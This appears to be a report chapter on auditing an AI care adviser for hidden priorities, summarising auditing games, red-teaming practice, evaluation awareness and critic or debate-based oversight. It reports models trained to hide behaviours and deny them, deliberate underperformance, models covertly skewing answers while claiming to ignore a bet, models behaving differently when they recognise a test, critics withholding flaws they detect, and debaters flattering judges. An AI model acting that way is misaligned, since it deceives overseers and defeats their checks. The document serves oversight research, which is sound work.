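The best way to learn whether auditors can find a hidden priority is an auditing game, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such games with human teams. In the first, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams detected a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). In the second, teams that could only send prompts and read the responses failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

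Success by three out of four teams is encouraging, but with so few teams the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because auditors who know the answer can't play again.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator to look for hidden behaviours in 56 models. They had trained each model to have one of 14 such behaviours and not to admit it. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse than the best prompting tools.

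Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Ordinary conversation exposed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. It rarely exposed models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. That behaviour appears only when the tester varies who is asking. A tool that generated examples of possible users exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

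With summaries of earlier automated tests, the investigator found deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs) but animal welfare less often (37 of 64), and its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. Investigators that read the summaries asked far fewer questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Human testers may well do the same, so some should start without seeing what their colleagues have found.

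These results may not carry over to human testers or to the council's adviser. Allowing ten guesses is generous, and the researchers warn that behaviours instilled by such narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge from ordinary training. And most of the 14 behaviours were not moral priorities. But the models were trained not to confess, which is a good reason to give little weight to the adviser's denial that cost mattered.

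### Priorities that nobody planted

Matched prompts have also exposed priorities in commercial models. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The researchers then swapped the sides. A model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that it was considering the bet, while the Claude models often claimed to be ignoring it.

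The researchers also tried more realistic tasks than asking how many spots giraffes have. In one, a user considering a better-paid but less interesting job asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude models described the research as more favourable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user already worked there. In another, coding agents graded answers that all came from the same model, and gave higher scores to those labelled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's agent but not in OpenAI's. The researchers developed most of these tests on Claude models first, so the results don't rank the companies fairly.

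Testers of the care adviser should likewise repeat their pairs in a realistic task. They could ask it to draft a care plan from a folder of case notes and other documents, including the council's price list. Price then appears where it would in real work, and nothing in particular suggests a test about cost.

### Systems that recognise a test

If an adviser can tell it is being tested, it may hide the priority that testers are looking for. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Their scores, measured as the area under the ROC curve, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal states of all six models it studied also distinguished test prompts from real ones.

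The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently in one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In the most relevant result, Betley and colleagues found that the bias on the giraffe question and others like it shrank on average when they added a note saying that the prompt was an evaluation.

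Testers can borrow that method by telling the adviser in half of their pairs that it is being evaluated. If price affects its advice less in those pairs, the adviser behaves differently when it detects a test. Even the pairs without the notice may then understate the problem, because the adviser may detect a test without being told.

Testers can also make their messages harder to recognise as tests. Real families write long, untidy messages, so testers could adapt real ones with permission. They could then mix these probes with real messages and ask a model to tell which are which. If it does little better than guessing, recognition is less of a worry. The council's past recommendations are another check, because they weren't made in response to a test. The people in those cases differ in many ways besides price, so the record can support the matched pairs but not replace them.

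### Recruiting and instructing testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large project that shows what can go wrong with open-ended instructions. The researchers asked 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly, giving them a few example topics and little other guidance. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 attempts. The researchers mostly paid per set of five conversations, and some workers filled in the same template repeatedly. Only two of the 115 people who answered a demographic survey were 65 or older, so a similar group would be a poor choice for testing advice about elderly care.

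Reviewers in that project also agreed poorly on which attempts had succeeded (kappa of 0.32). Matched pairs largely avoid this problem because it is usually obvious whether the recommendation changed.

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave their 225 testers much more specific instructions. A program randomly selected which rule the tester should try to make the model break, how hard to push and what kind of use to imitate. For some rules it also selected a demographic group to target. The testers picked their own topics. An instruction for testing the care adviser might read, "Write as a daughter. The council pays. Send the same message with the prices swapped, then ask for reasons." Random combinations also let researchers check whether price matters more when, for example, the woman herself is asking.

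The evidence that such instructions improve coverage is modest because it comes mainly from looking at a map of conversation topics. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that experts may find the instructions restrictive. A sensible compromise is to assign hypotheses for half of each session and leave the other half open, since the designers may not have thought of the best hypothesis.

Who judges the results may matter more than who asks the questions. In *STAR*, people from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. For other people, the paper gives the figure as 30% in one place and 39% in another. Testers from the targeted group were not significantly better at getting the model to break a rule. This is a reason to have older people and carers judge whether the care adviser's change of verdict was justified,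 even if others write the messages.

### Protecting testers

Testing moral advice can be distressing. Testers may spend hours on stories about neglect, dementia and dying parents, and the people with the most relevant experience may have lived through similar events. Ganguli and colleagues warned testers about sensitive content and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who had to read other people's conversations, could preview and skip any of them. They also had a group chat with the research staff and an optional well-being survey. Most who answered reported few negative emotions, but anyone badly upset may have left before answering.

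Weidinger and colleagues gave participants rest breaks and ways to opt out, and paid them for their time. Researchers testing the care adviser should do the same. An evaluator who has just moved a parent into a care home should be able to decline these cases without explaining why or losing pay.

Like raters, testers who argue with an adviser for hours may drift towards its views, so someone who hasn't read the conversation should decide whether the adviser's change of verdict was justified.

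## Helping human judges with AI-written critiques and debates

Testers can question an AI adviser for hours and still fail to notice what is wrong with its answers. Another AI model could help by listing possible faults for a person to check, or two models could argue about whether an answer has a fault while a person judges. Both ideas come from scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they struggle to judge unaided.

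### A critic lists possible faults

The answer recommending residential care doesn't mention the 84-year-old woman's wish to stay at home. A designer can give the son's message and this answer to a second model, the critic, and ask it for specific faults. A human judge then checks each reported fault against the message and the answer.

| Critic's claim | What the judge finds |
|---|---|
| The answer never mentions that she wants to stay in her own home | True, and serious |
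| The answer doesn't ask why she fell | False, because it suggests asking her doctor |
| "For hours" is too vague | True, but trivial |

The judge no longer has to spot the omission herself, but she has to reread the answer to tell the real fault from the invented one, because both sound equally plausible.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested whether model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries of short texts. Some of the summaries had a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. People looking for faults named the planted flaw 45% of the time when they could see up to eight critiques from a model, and 27% of the time when they couldn't. The people who had written the flawed summaries considered 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, and 73% of those made without it. But people made more criticisms with help, so the number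 of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.23 per summary to 0.39. The researchers had no summaries they knew to be flawless, so they couldn't measure a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than the reviewers did.

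For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than reviewers working alone. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by removing reports of bugs that didn't exist.

CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person marked down 6% of the "flawless" answers. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and the critiques may have led some reviewers to give lower ratings.

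### Two models argue before a judge

The other kind of help is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge who knows less than the debaters could still pick the right side.

For the care case, designers could assign one model to argue that the answer contains a moral reasoning error and another to argue that it doesn't. Suppose the accuser points out that the answer ignores the son's remark that his mother wants to stay at home, and quotes the remark. The defender replies that the family already knows what she wants. The accuser responds that an answer advising them to move her should include a reason why other concerns outweigh her wish. The defender then cites the answer's suggestion to ask her doctor about the falls, and the accuser replies that this concerns her health, not her choice.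 The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is flawed.

The designers can score the judge because they planted the omission. They couldn't score the judge if the models had debated whether the mother should move.

The best-known test with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they weren't allowed to read. Two models that had read it argued for opposite answers over three rounds, using a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, and 60% with no help. In consultancy, a single model argues for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Letting judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

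Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence. Without verifiable quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

### Debate on contested questions

Later experiments used subjects on which judges already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

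| Study | Help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. The larger figure in the abstract, 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views, is the difference between their final scores after debate and after consultancy, which had lowered their scores.

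The rise to 57.6% in the 2026 experiment is uncertain. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 67%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes after the debate did better (62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence), but letting the judges discuss the question added nothing. Debate did not help most of the weaker AI models tested as judges, so replacing the human judge with one looks unwise.

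In these debates, the judge didn't know which answer an AI system actually favoured, whereas people rating moral advice have usually seen the recommendation already. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Confirmation bias*, using 192 people and difficult questions, 75% of which GPT-4 could answer correctly. They told people that the model was right most of the time, and had half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it. This improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were false.

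All of these questions had factual answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, collected 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and had models debate 145 of them. Models won more often when they defended the view they had given before the debate, which the researchers take as support for the idea that lying is harder. But the judge was another language model, and it may have favored those views because it shared the debaters' moral leanings. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas. Neither study used human judges, so they can't show whether debate helps people find moral errors.

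### What can settle a moral dispute

Khan's judges could rely on a verified quotation, and programmers can run the code. Some claims about moral advice have an equivalent.

| Claim about the adviser's answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| It leaves out her wish | The son's message and the answer |
| It wrongly says that people in residential care don't fall | Records of falls |
| Its verdict doesn't follow from its reasons | A list of its premises and its verdict |
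| Its recommendation depends on price | The adviser's answers when the prices are swapped |
| It gives safety too much weight | Nothing that both sides have to accept |

Checking whether the adviser's answers change when prices are swapped is the closest thing to running code. If an accuser claims that cost drives the advice, anyone can give the adviser the matched pairs and count how many recommendations change. The judge can then see whether cost affected the advice without deciding how much it should matter.

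Models are often consistent enough for such a record to be informative. Before running their debates, Carro and colleagues asked each model about the dilemmas repeatedly and in different words, and dropped the dilemmas that got inconsistent answers. They then sorted the rest by the principles in conflict. For example, the models consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. A debater could cite such a pattern as evidence of a priority that the adviser hadn't mentioned.

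However, consistency can't show that a priority is right, since an adviser that always recommends the cheaper option is consistent about cost. And when two cases get different advice, the defender can point to a difference between them, such as steeper stairs in one woman's house. Matched pairs rule out the stairs as an explanation, but the judge still has to decide whether price is a good reason to treat the women differently. If the council requires the adviser to disclose any role cost played, the judge can apply that rule. Without such a rule, a debate about how much weight cost should get can help the judge understand both positions, but researchers have no basis for scoring the judge as right or wrong.

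### A critic that shares the adviser's priorities

If the council trained its critic on the same past decisions as its adviser, the critic might also treat the cheaper option as the sensible one and never object to it. Using a model from another developer may not help much, because even the best AI judges in *SLMJury* (2026) made mostly the same mistakes.

A critic may also fail to report a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared models' ability to recognize a flawed answer with their ability to explain the flaw, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two was smaller in larger models.

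Reviewing scientific papers is more like judging moral advice than debugging is, because reviewers have to weigh strengths against weaknesses with no set of correct answers to check against. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence. Authors and reviewers rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, yet 49.4% of respondents agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. The survey collected opinions and did not count missed faults, but the responses suggest that a good critique can still leave out something important.

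### Judges who defer to the critic

People who defer to AI advice may well defer to an AI's criticism of advice. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but a shared critique could plausibly reduce the variety of opinion that makes a panel useful.

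How a critic presents its findings affects how much it helps. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for checking the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. As people improved with practice, though, even the quotations stopped helping.

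For the care case, this suggests showing the son's sentence about his mother's wish beside the answer and letting the judge notice that the answer ignores it. Designers can also add a few invented faults to the critic's list to identify judges who accept criticisms without checking them.

### Debates won by rhetoric

A skilful debater may win with a bad case, especially if nothing in the dispute can be checked. Carro and colleagues ran debates on subjective questions and found that the AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second. When they told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, the model tended to choose the judge's side. Another AI judge compared arguments in pairs and rated those against the model's original position higher in quality.

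Designers can remove the advantage of speaking second by having both debaters write at the same time and showing half of the judges the arguments in reverse order. They should also swap which model accuses and which defends, and set equal word limits. These measures won't stop a debater from flattering the judge, or from hiding a flaw in an argument too complex for its opponent to untangle, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers rules with mathematical guarantees, but only for a limited class of problems that may not include moral disputes.

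Stronger models could be harder to oversee. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the system being overseen became stronger.

### Comparing people, the critic and both together

To find out whether an AI critic helps human judges, designers should test judges alone, the critic alone, and judges with the critic on the same set of answers, some clean and some with planted flaws. The judges who work alone must be different people from those who use the critic. The critic must be free to report no flaws, because a model that has to criticise something will object to every clean answer.

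People who use a critic also spend longer on each answer, so a fourth group should get the extra time without the critic. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that controls for time in this way, with 50 students reviewing research. Each student will submit a first review that they can't change, then either read fixed AI feedback or keep working alone for the same time.

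Here are invented results for a typical person in each group:

| Who judges | Flawed answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 1.28 |
| Person alone, extra time | 22 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1.28 |
| Critic alone | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 0.78 |
| Person with critic | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1.54 |

The critic catches the most flaws but also flags 16 answers that have none. A person working with the critic catches nearly as many flaws and rejects most of its false flags. Extra time alone only makes people slightly more likely to flag an answer.

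The pair should also beat a rule that combines their separate judgments, since such a rule requires no interaction. A rule that counts an answer as flawed only when a person and the critic both flag it independently will catch 35% of the flaws and wrongly flag 4% of the clean answers, for a d′ of 1.37. Jain and colleagues improved accuracy with a different rule, which used their AI's rating when it was confident and a majority vote of people when it wasn't. This rule was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for people alone. Giving the people quotations and search results raised the rule's accuracy to 91.3%.

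Totals can hide harm from deference, so designers should separate the flaws that the critic found from those it missed:

| Planted flaws | Person alone flags | Person with critic flags |
|---|---|---|
| 28 that the critic found | 14 | 24 |
| 12 that the critic missed | 6 | 2 |

In this example, people who use the critic do better overall but catch fewer of the flaws it missed, perhaps because they assume its list is complete. Having them record the flaws they find before they see the list might prevent this.

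Designers can test debate by adding a group of judges who see debates. When an answer has no error, one debater still has to argue that it does, so the false-alarm rate measures how often a false accusation persuades judges.

Hidden moral priorities need a separate comparison on the sets of answers that follow a secret rule. A critic given several hundred recommendations and the prices in each case can look for the pattern much faster than a person could. A person can then swap the prices in some of the cases the critic cites and ask the adviser again.
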